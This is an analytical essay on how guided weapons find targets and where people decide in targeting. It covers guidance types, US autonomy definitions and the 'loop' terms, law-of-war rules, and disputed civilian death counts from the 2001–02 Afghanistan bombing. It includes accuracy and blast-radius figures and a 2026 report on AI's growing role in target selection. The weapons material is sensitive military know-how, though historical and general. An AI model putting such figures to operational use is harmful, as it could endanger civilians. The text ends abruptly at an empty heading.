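# Human judgement in targeting: the pilot's decision and the weapon's own sensing

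## How guided weapons find their targets and where people decide

A guided weapon is a bomb, missile, torpedo or shell that corrects its course after release. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) dates the first combat successes of recognisably modern guided weapons to 1943. Most guided weapons go to an object or point that a person has chosen, but some search an area and select what to strike from what their own sensors detect. Since 2014, governments have met under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss lethal weapons that work this way. Much of their disagreement is over which decisions about a use of force a person has to make and which a person may leave to a machine.

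Two attacks on the same convoy of lorries show the difference. In the first, a pilot picks out the third lorry on a cockpit screen, holds a laser spot on it and releases a bomb, which steers to the spot. In the second, the pilot sends a munition to the same stretch of road, where it flies a search pattern, compares what it detects with stored descriptions of military vehicles, and dives on a lorry that matches. A person chose the specific lorry in the first attack, but only the road, the time period and the type of vehicle in the second.

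### Types of guidance

Where an unguided bomb lands depends on the aircraft's speed and direction, the bomb's shape and the wind. Correll (2010), in *The Emergence of Smart Bombs*, notes that releasing a bomb half a second late can cause a miss of hundreds of feet. The usual measure of scatter is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the weapons fall. For the Second World War, Correll gives a CEP of about 1,200 feet for American bombers in 1943, while Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives 3,300 feet for American bombs dropped on Germany. With either figure, a crew aiming at one lorry was in practice attacking the whole area around it.

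With laser guidance, aiming continues after release until the bomb hits. Someone points a laser at the target, and the light scatters back in a widening cone. The seeker (the sensor in the bomb's nose) detects the laser spot and moves the fins to keep it in the centre of its view. When American crews tested the method in Vietnam in 1968, one aircraft circled the target and held the beam on it while others dropped bombs into the cone, which was almost a mile across at bombing height. The beam had to stay on the target for the roughly 30 seconds the bombs took to land, so one crew could release a bomb while another decided where it went. Later targeting pods let one aircraft do both jobs. The beam needs clear air, and cloud over the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam on 27 April 1972 forced crews to attack with television-guided bombs instead.

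A television-guided bomb carries a camera. The crew locks the bomb's tracker onto the target's image, and the bomb steers to keep that image in place. The Walleye, which the US Navy introduced in 1967, needed sharp contrast to lock on, and according to Correll, the weather and the look of Vietnamese targets often made it fail. Some later television-guided weapons send the picture back by radio so an operator can keep steering them after release.

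Satellite guidance works without a view of the target. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that steers a bomb to set coordinates by satellite and inertial navigation, was first used in combat over Kosovo and Serbia in 1999. Ground staff can load the coordinates before take-off, or the crew can enter them in flight. The bomb works at night and through cloud or smoke, but is slightly less accurate than a laser-guided one. It has no seeker, so it steers to its coordinates regardless of what is there. A basic JDAM would be a poor choice against the convoy, because the lorries would have driven on. Watts concludes that precision munitions in general need "precision information", which for a JDAM may come from an analyst the pilot never meets.

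Fire-and-forget weapons home on a target that a person has chosen, without further help from the operator. The American Fido torpedo of 1943 used hydrophones around its body to detect a submarine's noise and steer towards it. The Sidewinder missile, first used in combat in 1958, follows the heat of an aircraft. The operator chooses which submarine or aircraft to attack, but because the target is moving, the point where the weapon meets it depends on the seeker.

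A searching munition starts with less information about its target. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered American service in the early 1980s, flew towards a ship's estimated position. If it detected no ship there, it used radar to search the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small American weapon for hunting missile launchers, could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, reports that LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service because the Defense Department's leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A radio link to an operator would have helped, but it would have added cost and a new weakness for an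 enemy to exploit.

The CBU-105, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, falls between homing and searching weapons because a person chooses a group of targets and the weapon selects individual targets within it. It is a dispenser that glides to a concentration of vehicles and scatters 40 submunitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle and attack it.

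The table covers the same four questions for each type of weapon. Most entries in the last column are inferences from how the weapons work, and individual models differ.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target? | Who fixes the place? | Who fixes the moment? | Who can still stop the attack after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided bomb | Planners or crew | The crew by its aim, subject to wind and error | The crew, at release | Nobody |
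| Laser-guided bomb | Planners, crew or a controller on the ground | Whoever holds the laser, up to impact | The crew that releases it | Whoever holds the laser, by moving the spot to empty ground |
| Television-guided bomb | Planners or crew | The crew, by locking onto an image | The crew, at release | Nobody, unless a radio link lets an operator steer |
| Satellite-guided bomb | Planners, crew or a controller on the ground | Whoever supplies the coordinates | The crew, at release | Nobody, with a basic JDAM |
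| Fire-and-forget weapon | The operator | The seeker, by following the chosen target | The operator, at launch | Usually nobody |
| Submunitions over a chosen group | People choose the group, each submunition its vehicle | People fix the area, sensors the point | The crew, to within seconds | Nobody |
| Searching munition | The weapon, from types that people have approved | The weapon, inside an area that people have set | The weapon, within a time limit | Nobody, unless it has a radio link |

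### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Release comes late in an attack. American forces describe the whole sequence, which soldiers also call the kill chain, in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. With the convoy, a drone or radar finds vehicles on the road. Analysts fix them by working out exactly where and what they are. Someone tracks them as they move. To "target", in this narrow sense, is to decide. A commander or a delegate picks a weapon, checks the rules and the likely harm to civilians, and gives or refuses permission. The crew engages. Then someone assesses the result and considers whether to strike again.

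Who does this work depends heavily on the time available. In a planned attack, which American doctrine calls "deliberate", staff can spend days or weeks studying a bunker or a bridge and consulting imagery analysts and lawyers, and the pilot takes off with the coordinates already loaded. In a short-notice or "dynamic" attack, the target appears when the aircraft are already in the air, and the crew, a controller on the ground and a distant headquarters go through the six steps in minutes. An attack on the convoy would normally be dynamic. Planning leaves more time to check and question the information than a short-notice decision does, but it relies on an older view of the target, and the facts may have changed by the time the bomb arrives.

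With a searching munition, people give permission before anyone has found a particular target. After release, the weapon finds, fixes and tracks the target and does part of the deciding. According to Work, a person selects the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a person activates it.

Machines can also take part in the earlier steps without any change to the bomb. Military software already points operators to possible targets and ranks them, so a pilot may hold a laser on a lorry that a program first suggested. This use is growing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. Under the revision, artificial intelligence is expected to compare data from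 several sensors, shorten the time from detection to attack, and, in some future systems, initiate actions while people monitor. The revision also warns against relying too much on such output without human oversight. The type of guidance therefore shows who steered the weapon to the lorry, but not whether a person or a program first identified the lorry as a target.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and "the loop"

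The most influential definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons come from Directive 3000.09, a US Department of Defense policy. In its 2012 wording, which Work quotes, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that both kinds allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not specify when people must be involved or how much.

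Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on the phrase about groups. If the pilot selects the convoy and releases a CBU-105 over it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, although no person picked any single vehicle. If the pilot sends a LOCAAS to look for military vehicles along the same road, it counts as autonomous. In both cases a sensor picks out the vehicle to hit. Work acknowledges that some readers think the CBU-105 breaks the policy for this reason, and replies that the text expressly allows a person to select a group. He is right about the text, but it sets no numerical limit on how large or scattered a group may be, and an ambulance that has joined the convoy becomes part of what the pilot selected even if the pilot never considered it.

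The directive excludes unguided munitions, mines, and laser-guided munitions, which it treats as guided by hand by the operator. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had the same exclusions. Work lists laser-guided weapons as fire-and-forget, but that label suits only the aircraft that dropped the bomb and left. The directive better describes the crew that held a beam on a bridge for half a minute. It also excludes one of Work's main examples of an autonomous weapon, a seabed mine named CAPTOR that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and these cases support his complaint. The directive may soon change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according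 to NDTV.

Public debate mostly uses simpler terms. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can stop an attack that the weapon would otherwise complete, and out of the loop if they can do neither once the weapon is activated. An ordinary pistol is an in-the-loop weapon. Work's examples of on-the-loop control are air defences such as the American Patriot and Aegis systems in their automatic modes, which select and engage incoming aircraft or missiles but can be overridden by an operator.

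These labels mean little until someone specifies the loop, which might be the flight of one submunition, the release of one bomb, or all six steps of the targeting cycle. The pilot who drops a CBU-105 is in the loop for the attack on the convoy but out of it for the choice of each vehicle. As a result, careful writers contradict one another. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, citing a self-aiming rifle that chooses when to fire at a target a person has selected. Work applies the same phrase to weapons that select targets for themselves. The entry classes Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun, both defences against incoming fire, as out of the loop because people can intervene in principle but monitor and react far more slowly than the machine.

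*Warfare* discusses a sentry gun that shoots at anything that moves in a given area once a commander switches it on. The commander can also switch it off. *Warfare* classes the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and engages targets. This seems sounder than classing it as on the loop, because if an off switch were enough to put a person on the loop, almost every powered weapon with a working radio link would qualify, whether or not anyone was watching. However, the classification ignores a real difference between a gun with an attentive supervisor and a gun without one.

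Official statements are loose in the same way, perhaps unintentionally. In reply to Bloomberg's questions about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That could mean that a person approves every strike, or equally that a person approves an operation in the morning and software chooses targets all afternoon, if only the morning's decision counts as critical. The official also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which is a much more definite claim because it specifies the decision.

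### The three legal rules

The decision to attack must satisfy three principles of the law of war, whatever the weapon. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in treaty form. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts the three principles.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. An army lorry carrying shells is a lawful target, but a lorry of the same make carrying flour to a village is not. Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. There is no formula for weighing the two, and an attack on the army lorry that would be proportionate in open country may be excessive once it drives into a market. The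 rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians as far as feasible, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Sources disagree about what these rules require of the machine itself. *Warfare* reads them as barring the use of any autonomous weapon that cannot itself tell combatants from civilians and understand the context. Work holds that the rules bind only people, that a weapon makes no legal determinations, and that whoever authorises or operates it must therefore know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings to judge that the attack is lawful. On Work's view, a fairly crude sensor may be acceptable in deep water, where there are no civilian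 objects, but unacceptable on a road.

The choice of guidance matters most directly for the duty to cancel an attack. If a bus pulls up beside the third lorry, the pilot holding the laser can still move the spot into a field as long as a few seconds remain, but a crew that has released a JDAM can no longer redirect it. When a munition searches for its own target and has no radio link, people can protect civilians only before launch, by choosing a road, an hour and a class of vehicle for which a wrong match is unlikely.

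## Accuracy and the right target: the argument over bombing in 2001 and 2002

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, to destroy al-Qaeda and defeat the Taliban government that had sheltered it. In *AFGHANISTAN*, an article for the left-wing newspaper Green Left Weekly, Pearce (2002) quotes the campaign's commander, General Tommy Franks, calling it the most accurate war in American history. Critics had by then calculated that it killed more civilians per bomb than NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo and Serbia, in which a smaller share of the bombs were guided. Both claims can be true, because accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point, regardless of whether civilians are there.

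### What circular error probable measures

Half of the weapons aimed at a point should fall within one circular error probable (CEP) of it. Working out the share that falls within some other distance takes an assumption about how the misses scatter. The usual one is that they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), centred on the aim point and with the same spread in every direction. If the standard deviation in each direction is σ, the share of weapons within a radius r is 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting that share to one half gives a CEP of about 1.18σ, and the formula becomes:

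share within r = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

The Pentagon required the JDAM, a satellite-guided tail kit, to have a circular error probable (CEP) of 13 metres, meaning that half the bombs would fall within 13 metres of the aim point. *Disappearing the Dead* (Conetta, 2004) reports that it achieved 10.3 metres in tests. Carl Conetta directed the Project on Defense Alternatives, a think tank in Massachusetts, and was a critic of the war. The share of bombs falling within a distance r is 1 − 1/2^((r/CEP)²), so with the required CEP about 94% would fall within 26 metres and 99.8% within 39 metres.

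If someone gives the bombs coordinates a kilometre from the lorry they are meant to hit, half still fall within 13 metres of the coordinates and 94% within 26 metres, but all of them land about a kilometre from the lorry. Bombs with a CEP of 3 metres would only land closer together around the wrong point. The distance between the target's real position and the coordinates is called the target location error. According to Conetta, the CEP of a satellite-guided weapon usually allows for the small location errors that come with any measuring system, but not for a misread number, a jammed fin or bad intelligence. Under the formula, a miss of 100 metres is practically impossible with a CEP of 13 metres. Yet he cites estimates that between 1% and 10% of launches suffer a mechanical or electronic malfunction, and thinks the true figure is probably a few per cent.

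CEP also doesn't account for the size of the blast. By Conetta's figures, a 2,000-pound bomb destroys or severely damages almost everything within 35 metres, and a 500-pound bomb almost everything within 20. With those radii, the formula gives a 2,000-pound JDAM a better than 99% chance of landing close enough to destroy its target, and a 500-pound one about 81%. Conetta argues that large warheads therefore compensated for satellite guidance being less accurate than laser guidance. But a 2,000-pound bomb also endangers people near the target, giving unprotected soldiers in the open within 100 metres an 83% chance of a disabling injury.

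### Four errors and who could correct them

A guided bomb can hit the wrong people because it misses its aim point, its coordinates are wrong, someone has misidentified the target, or the scene has changed since the decision to attack.

Guidance was invented to reduce misses. A seeker can correct a bomb's course as it falls, and so can a person steering by laser or television, but nobody can correct the course of a basic JDAM whose guidance fails. William Arkin, a former US Army intelligence analyst who had inspected bombed sites in Iraq and Yugoslavia, compared guidance failures for *'Smarter' bombs still hit civilians*, a survey The Christian Science Monitor published in October 2002. He said that a laser-guided bomb that loses its laser spot may land a mile or more away, while a JDAM that loses its satellite signal falls back on its inertial system, which usually brings it within 50 yards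 of the target.

Wrong coordinates can send a working bomb to the wrong place. The Christian Science Monitor's *Precision weapons, human error* attributes NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 to outdated targeting maps. A pilot who can see the aim point and knows what the target should look like may notice the mistake, and a weapon that compares its camera's view with a stored picture may also detect it. A basic JDAM has no picture to compare, but Lowe, in *Smarter Bombs*, looked forward to munitions that would use one to pick out the right building as they approached it. Neither the pilot's check nor the weapon's is much use among similar office blocks at night.

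On 5 December 2001 American special forces were fighting the Taliban alongside Afghan fighters led by Hamid Karzai, who later became president. An American controller on the ground used a GPS receiver to find the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed the receiver's battery. When it came back on, it showed its own position, and he passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber. The crew released a 2,000-pound JDAM, which hit the controller's own side. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire*, written within days, reported three Americans and six Afghans killed and about 40 people injured. Conetta reports eight coalition soldiers killed, and Karzai and 20 others injured.

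The newspaper contrasted the bomb's 13-metre accuracy with its landing within 100 metres of American troops, although it listed wrong coordinates among the possible causes. Judging by what the controller had passed on, the bomb probably landed very close to its programmed coordinates. The B-52's crew were too high to tell one group of armed men from another by eye, and a seeker designed to find armed men would have found some without distinguishing friendly troops from enemy ones. A much simpler check that would have worked was for someone in the aircraft, or a computer, to compare the target's coordinates with the controller's reported position. Officers wanted friendly troops at least a quarter of a mile from a bomb of that size, so a match between the two positions should have stopped the release.

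Such a comparison could not have exposed the mistake at Amiriyah, in Baghdad, because the coordinates, the bombs and the aim were all as intended. At 4:30 a.m. on 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, two 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs went through ten feet of hardened concrete and exploded inside an air-raid shelter that the Pentagon believed was a command centre, killing 408 civilians. Arkin, who went to Iraq after the war with a Harvard study team, saw hospital records that confirmed the number.

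American analysts had detected electronic signals from the building, and satellites had shown many people and vehicles going in and out. Charles Heyman, the editor of *Jane's World Armies*, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Iraqis had put an antenna on the roof and run a cable from it to a real communications centre 300 yards away. He said the Pentagon found this out much later. If he is right, the signals were a decoy. The traffic was weak evidence in any case, because a shelter would have produced it too. A pilot would have seen the expected roof and antenna, and a sensor comparing the building with a stored image would have confirmed the match. The analysts needed to know who was going inside. After the attack, Washington required its own approval for further targets in central Baghdad, which added a second review but did not necessarily give the reviewers any new information.

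In other cases of misidentification, a better look might have prevented the mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *'This Is Not a Business of Perfection'* blames an American F-16 pilot's misjudgement for a bombing at the Kosovo village of Meja in 1999. In April 2002, another F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers who were training at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar. But being close to a target does not guarantee that it is identified correctly. Fleeson (2002), in *The Civilian Casualty Conundrum*, describes a night raid on the town of Uruzgan in January 2002, in which American soldiers arrived on foot and shot men who had apparently been collecting weapons for the provincial governor. Some of the dead were wearing plastic handcuffs. Conetta calls trained marksmen the only truly precise weapons in the American arsenal, and the soldiers at Uruzgan were within rifle range of their targets. A weapon's sensor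 can correct a misidentification only if the two kinds of target differ in something it measures, such as heat or shape, and it cannot measure allegiance.

The last kind of error can happen without any mistake at the time of the decision. In May 1999 NATO planners had confirmed that a site at Korisa, in Kosovo, held a special police command post and several artillery pieces. Serb authorities had apparently then brought refugees down from the hills to a parking area beside it, where they slept. American F-16s dropped two laser-guided and six unguided bombs, and Serb officials said that 79 refugees died. *NATO, U.S. Claim Milosevic Uses Refugees as Human Shields*, a report from the American military news service DVIDS, gives the Pentagon's statement that NATO did not know the refugees were there. A pilot with a clear enough picture could have seen them and held off. A weapon with a seeker built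 to find the command post would have found it, and could have turned away only if its designers had also built it to look for people near the target.

### Counting the dead in Afghanistan

In *Operation Enduring Freedom*, a report of 18 January 2002, Conetta (2002) tried to explain why bombing had killed more civilians in Afghanistan than in Kosovo and Serbia, even though fewer bombs were used. He estimated that 1,000 to 1,300 civilians had died in Afghanistan by 1 January. American forces had used at least 12,000 bombs and missiles there by 10 December, compared with 23,000 in the earlier campaign. Human Rights Watch had found about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents in that campaign. Conetta put the Afghan rate of deaths per bomb at "perhaps four times higher", which is consistent with the 8 to 11 deaths per 100 bombs in Afghanistan and about 2 in the Balkans that these figures give.

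Conetta's explanation was partly that the Americans had used fewer laser-guided bombs, with a CEP of 3 to 8 metres, and more satellite-guided ones, at 10 to 13 metres. Pearce quotes his calculation that a CEP of 10 metres instead of 8 enlarges the circle that catches half the bombs from 2,100 to 3,300 square feet. This seems unlikely to explain much of a fourfold rise, since a 2,000-pound bomb kills out to 35 metres however it is guided. Conetta also inferred from the higher death rate that the bombing had been "less accurate", but the rate could rise even if every bomb hit its aim point, as long as more aim points were near civilians. *Strange Victory*, his longer study of the war for the Project on Defense Alternatives, better explains the rise by the decision to overthrow the Taliban and the heavy reliance on bombing to do it.

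Marc Herold, an economist at the University of New Hampshire who opposed the war, reached a much higher total. His *A Dossier on Civilian Victims of United States' Aerial Bombing of Afghanistan* counted 3,767 civilian deaths between 7 October and 6 December 2001. He compiled them from newspapers, news agencies and aid organisations in many countries, and deliberately gave American and British sources no extra weight. He looked for corroboration and trusted detailed accounts more than vague ones. For example, when a bomb hit a Red Crescent clinic in Kandahar on 31 October, the Taliban reported 11 deaths and the Pentagon said the bomb had missed. Journalists found a crater in the middle of the building, and a doctor reported 15 dead, which is the figure Herold used. He left out a report of at least 120 deaths from a second bomb at a mosque in Jalalabad. He considered his total an underestimate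 because he had no data for some days.

Herold mentioned bad guidance, human error and proximity to military targets as causes of the deaths, but mainly blamed American planners' willingness to bomb populated areas. The Soviet-backed government of the 1980s had put many Afghan garrisons in towns. On this view, most of the deaths involved no error, because the crews hit their intended targets and killed people who lived nearby.

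Fleeson criticises both men for relying entirely on other people's reports and for mixing careful reconstructions with second-hand claims. Her examples are more damaging to Herold. Jeffrey Isaac, a political scientist at Indiana University, traced one of Herold's figures, 400 deaths in the first week, to an opinion article that gave no evidence. Many of Herold's citations led to the Pakistan News Service, which largely repackaged stories from other websites. An Afghan reporter, Mohammed Ismail, told the Associated Press that he had seen eight bodies after a strike in Kabul, that his agency's dispatch changed the number to 20, and that Taliban radio made it 30. Herold's refusal to rank his sources matters more because this kind of rewriting pushed the total up, so the errors did not cancel out. He later reduced his estimate to between 3,000 and 3,400. His journal article *US bombing and Afghan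 civilian deaths* still puts it at well over 3,000.

Conetta used only Western reports. He compared counts from reporters and witnesses at the scene with counts from refugees and others far away, concluded that the distant counts were four or five times too high, and scaled them down. He told Fleeson that nobody had used the method before. The correction is sensible, but it assumes that reports from remote villages were exaggerated about as much as reports from the places journalists had reached.

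Reporters who visited the sites also reached different totals. An Associated Press team spent much of January examining hospital records and bombed sites and interviewing witnesses. It counted 500 to 600 deaths but warned that the total was not definitive. The *Boston Globe* used similar methods and estimated 1,000. Such counts probably miss people, because Afghans bury their dead quickly, many families had fled, and some districts were too dangerous to visit. The Pentagon could have narrowed the range with its own strike records, but it declined to give any total and said that verification was impossible. The Christian Science Monitor's October survey estimated 850 to 1,300. The true number is probably nearer to that range than to Herold's figure, though nobody established it.

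### Cluster bombs

Human Rights Watch investigated a narrower question in Afghanistan. A three-person team spent March 2002 visiting more than 250 sites, with one researcher assigned to cluster bombs, casings that open in the air and scatter bomblets. The team had the list of cluster strikes that the United States had given the United Nations to help with clearance. It recorded positions, examined debris and interviewed witnesses, which was a stronger method than any count from press reports.

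Human Rights Watch's *Fatally Flawed*, published in December 2002, reports that American aircraft dropped about 1,228 cluster bombs containing 248,056 bomblets in 232 strikes between October and March. These were about 5% of all the bombs they dropped in that period. The researchers confirmed at least 25 civilian deaths during strikes in or near populated places, but did not try to find every victim. They concluded that the United States had not aimed at civilians, but that some of the attacks could count as indiscriminate and that in some cases it had not taken all feasible precautions.

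A CEP is of little use for judging a cluster bomb. One of the two main models, the CBU-103, had a new tail kit that corrected for wind, and General John Jumper, the Air Force chief of staff, called its high-altitude strikes "highly successful". The kit steers the casing, which then scatters 202 bomblets over an oval up to 800 feet long. Human Rights Watch did not find enough evidence to judge whether the kit had worked. The timing of the explosions is also imprecise, because some bomblets go off long after they land. If 5% failed to explode on landing, which the researchers considered a conservative assumption, more than 12,400 remained on the ground. By November 2002 bomblets had killed or injured at least 127 civilians and two deminers. The aircrews did not choose when or where the unexploded bomblets would go off, and the usual victims were shepherds, farmers and children collecting firewood.

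### Whether precision reduced harm

Defenders of the bombing compared it with earlier wars. Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University told the Los Angeles Times in 1999 that the record on civilian harm was "still remarkably good" by the standard of all previous warfare. The Los Angeles Times noted that unguided bombs had killed as many as 35,000 people in Dresden in two days. Richard King, a retired Air Force colonel, told Fleeson that planners now reject a target if striking it might kill many civilians, because the reaction would cancel the military gain. Arkin, often a critic of the armed forces, saw Amiriyah as evidence of how efficient guided bombing had already become. He said that more than a tenth of all the civilians killed in the 1991 air war died in that one building, and that nearly 50,000 allied sorties had produced only about half a dozen incidents with many civilian dead in Baghdad.

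The Christian Science Monitor noted, however, that civilian deaths per bomb had risen from war to war even as the share of bombs that were guided rose from 3% in 1991 to 30% in 1999 and nearly 70% in Afghanistan. Armed Forces Journal's *lowering risk* instead gives shares of slightly more than 7%, 35% and 56% for the same three campaigns, and The Week's *A new generation of smart bombs* gives 9% for the Gulf War and 60% for Afghanistan. The sources may have counted different months or included different weapons, but all of them show a steep rise.

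Deaths per bomb is a poor measure of whether the rise did any good. Suppose that in one war 100 unguided bombs destroy a bridge and kill ten civilians, and in a later war two guided bombs destroy a similar bridge and kill two. Deaths per bomb rise from 0.1 to 1, even though deaths per bridge fall from ten to two. An air force can therefore look worse on this measure because it dropped fewer bombs. Something like this happened in 1991, when, according to The Week, the 9% of bombs that were guided did 75% of the damage to key targets.

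Testing Arkin's side of the argument also requires the number of targets destroyed, and there is little public data on this for Afghanistan. StrategyPage's *Afghanistan* (2002), a news digest that cites no source, claims that American bombing hit some 75% of its intended targets there, compared with about 40% in 1999. The table treats those percentages, very roughly, as the share of bombs that hit. It pairs the two counts that stop around the end of 2001 with the December figure for bombs. It pairs the Associated Press count from February with a later total of 18,000 from MERIP, a research organisation that covers the Middle East.

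| Campaign and source of death count | Civilian deaths | Bombs and missiles | Deaths per 100 bombs | Deaths per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo and Serbia, Human Rights Watch | 500 | 23,000 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Afghanistan, Associated Press | 500–600 | 18,000 | 2.8–3.3 | 3.7–4.4 |
| Afghanistan, Conetta | 1,000–1,300 | 12,000 | 8.3–10.8 | 11–14 |
| Afghanistan, Herold | 3,767 | 12,000 | 31 | 42 |

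All three Afghan counts give more deaths per bomb than in 1999, although the increase ranges from just over a quarter to fourteenfold. Deaths per hit rise with Conetta's count and fall with the Associated Press's, but the fall disappears if one divides by 12,000 bombs instead of 18,000. The evidence therefore supports the critics on deaths per bomb, but leaves open whether destroying a target killed more or fewer civilians than before. Deaths per hit is also a flawed measure because it counts a bomb on the wrong building as a success if someone aimed it there, so Amiriyah would count as two hits.

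Both measures also take the list of targets as given, but accuracy affects which targets are chosen. Fred Kaplan, a writer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that the improved accuracy of guided bombs had "emboldened commanders" in 1999 to attack more of the targets that required it. An officer who would never have dropped unguided bombs on a ministry in a crowded street may accept the risk with a JDAM. Deaths per target could then fall while total deaths rose. King's claim that planners reject such targets is about human judgement, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq provided some evidence about it. Human Rights Watch credits American and British planners there with bombing at night, when fewer people were on the streets, and with choosing fuzes and angles of attack that contained the blast, but it found that the flawed targeting of Iraqi leaders was the worst failure of the air war.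 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had to personally approve any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Conetta cites a *New York Times* report that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. They may have held back others they expected him to refuse.

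## What a pilot decides when releasing a guided bomb

People far from the aircraft give that kind of approval, usually before it takes off. How much they leave for the pilot to decide depends on what the pilot can see and on whether anyone can redirect the bomb as it falls.

### A planned strike through cloud

In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Merel Ekelhof works through an example of a routine mission. An F-16 carrying JDAM guided bombs has to hit a military compound on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud. Ekelhof, who researched targeting at VU University Amsterdam for the Dutch defence and foreign ministries, based the example mostly on interviews because few people have written about what aircrews do at this stage.

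Before take-off the pilot receives a package that describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons, the weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians. In this case the expected harm is low, provided the attack follows certain measures to limit it. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked the target and approved it. The pilot loads the coordinates, along with the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should arrive.

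The pilot then goes through the six steps from find to assess, most of which involve little more than flying. To find the compound, the pilot navigates to the area from which a bomb can reach it. Fixing it would normally mean confirming with sensors that this is the right place, but in this weather the pilot typically relies on the earlier validation. Tracking a building takes no effort. The "target" step took place on the ground, and because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again by radio. Once the aircraft is in range, a computer proposes the best moment for release. The pilot presses the switch, which aircrews call "pickling", and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. Afterwards the pilot may be able to report only that it hit.

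On one reading, the pilot has made an informed decision. The pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it, and releases the bomb to bring that about. This is still a decision even though the pilot relies on other people's information, just as a judge relies on someone else's account when signing a search warrant for a house the judge has never seen.

The pilot's decision can also be read as pressing a button because a computer gave the cue. Ekelhof quotes Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, as saying that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense.

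The computer's cue is the less worrying part, since it concerns range and flight path, which a person would calculate less accurately. The pilot could hold back the bomb if a radio call cancelled the strike, the bomb had a fault, or the coordinates did not match the briefing. The pilot could also refuse an order that looked plainly unlawful on paper. But if a bus full of visitors had reached the compound an hour earlier, nothing in the cockpit would show it. The pilot therefore decides whether to carry out an approved attack but, unlike a judge who can question a police officer, has almost no part in judging whether the compound is still a proper target.

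The pilot's view is poor partly because of the weather and the aircraft. Theisen (2003), in *Ground-Aided Precision Strike*, says a B-2 bomber's crew can take a near-photographic radar image of the target area and correct the coordinates in flight. That would help with a misplaced aim point, though probably not with the visitors. Theisen, who had commanded a B-2 squadron, also reports that one bomber could hit up to 24 aim points in a single pass. He expected a later load of 80 smaller JDAMs to overwhelm a two-person crew who had to change all the aim points quickly. Such a crew could hardly consider each bomb separately.

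According to Ekelhof, in short-notice attacks controllers give the pilot only the information needed to attack effectively, and pilots may not even know what type of target they are attacking.

### The aviators' objection

American naval aviators complained in 2002 that the public thought their work was just pressing buttons. Erwin's *Navy aviation* quotes Captain Dave Mercer, who had commanded an air wing over Afghanistan, describing this misconception: "you hit a button, the weapon comes off, you go back to the carrier". Mercer objected that crews had to fly into danger to put bombs on target. They typically released laser-guided bombs from about 15,000 feet and JDAMs from about 30,000, and the weapons took considerable skill to use. A pilot could do all of this without having any say over the target, so it does not answer Article 36.

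Lieutenant Commander Scott Harrill, an F/A-18 pilot, gave better evidence of judgement in another article by the journalist Erwin, in *Naval aviation*. He flew seven missions in two weeks of October 2001, and on two of them he received new targets after take-off. He reached the target eight or nine hours after the briefing, by which time a good deal could have changed. Because the threat from the ground was low, crews could make practice runs and drop their bombs on the second or third pass. In clear weather, a practice run lets the pilot compare the place with the description. But the new targets came from controllers in other aircraft, so Harrill was mostly checking other people's choices.

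Three officers from the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt went further in *'We Were Great'* (2002), a letter to the naval magazine Proceedings. They argued that even unmanned aircraft needed operators with pilots' "skills, experience, and tactical judgment". Aviators had a stake in this argument, and Mercer said he was glad he would not be around to see unmanned aircraft replace fliers. Official inquiries into failed attacks are a harder test of the argument, because they examined pilots who could see the target and could have stopped the attack.

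### Holding fire and steering a bomb away

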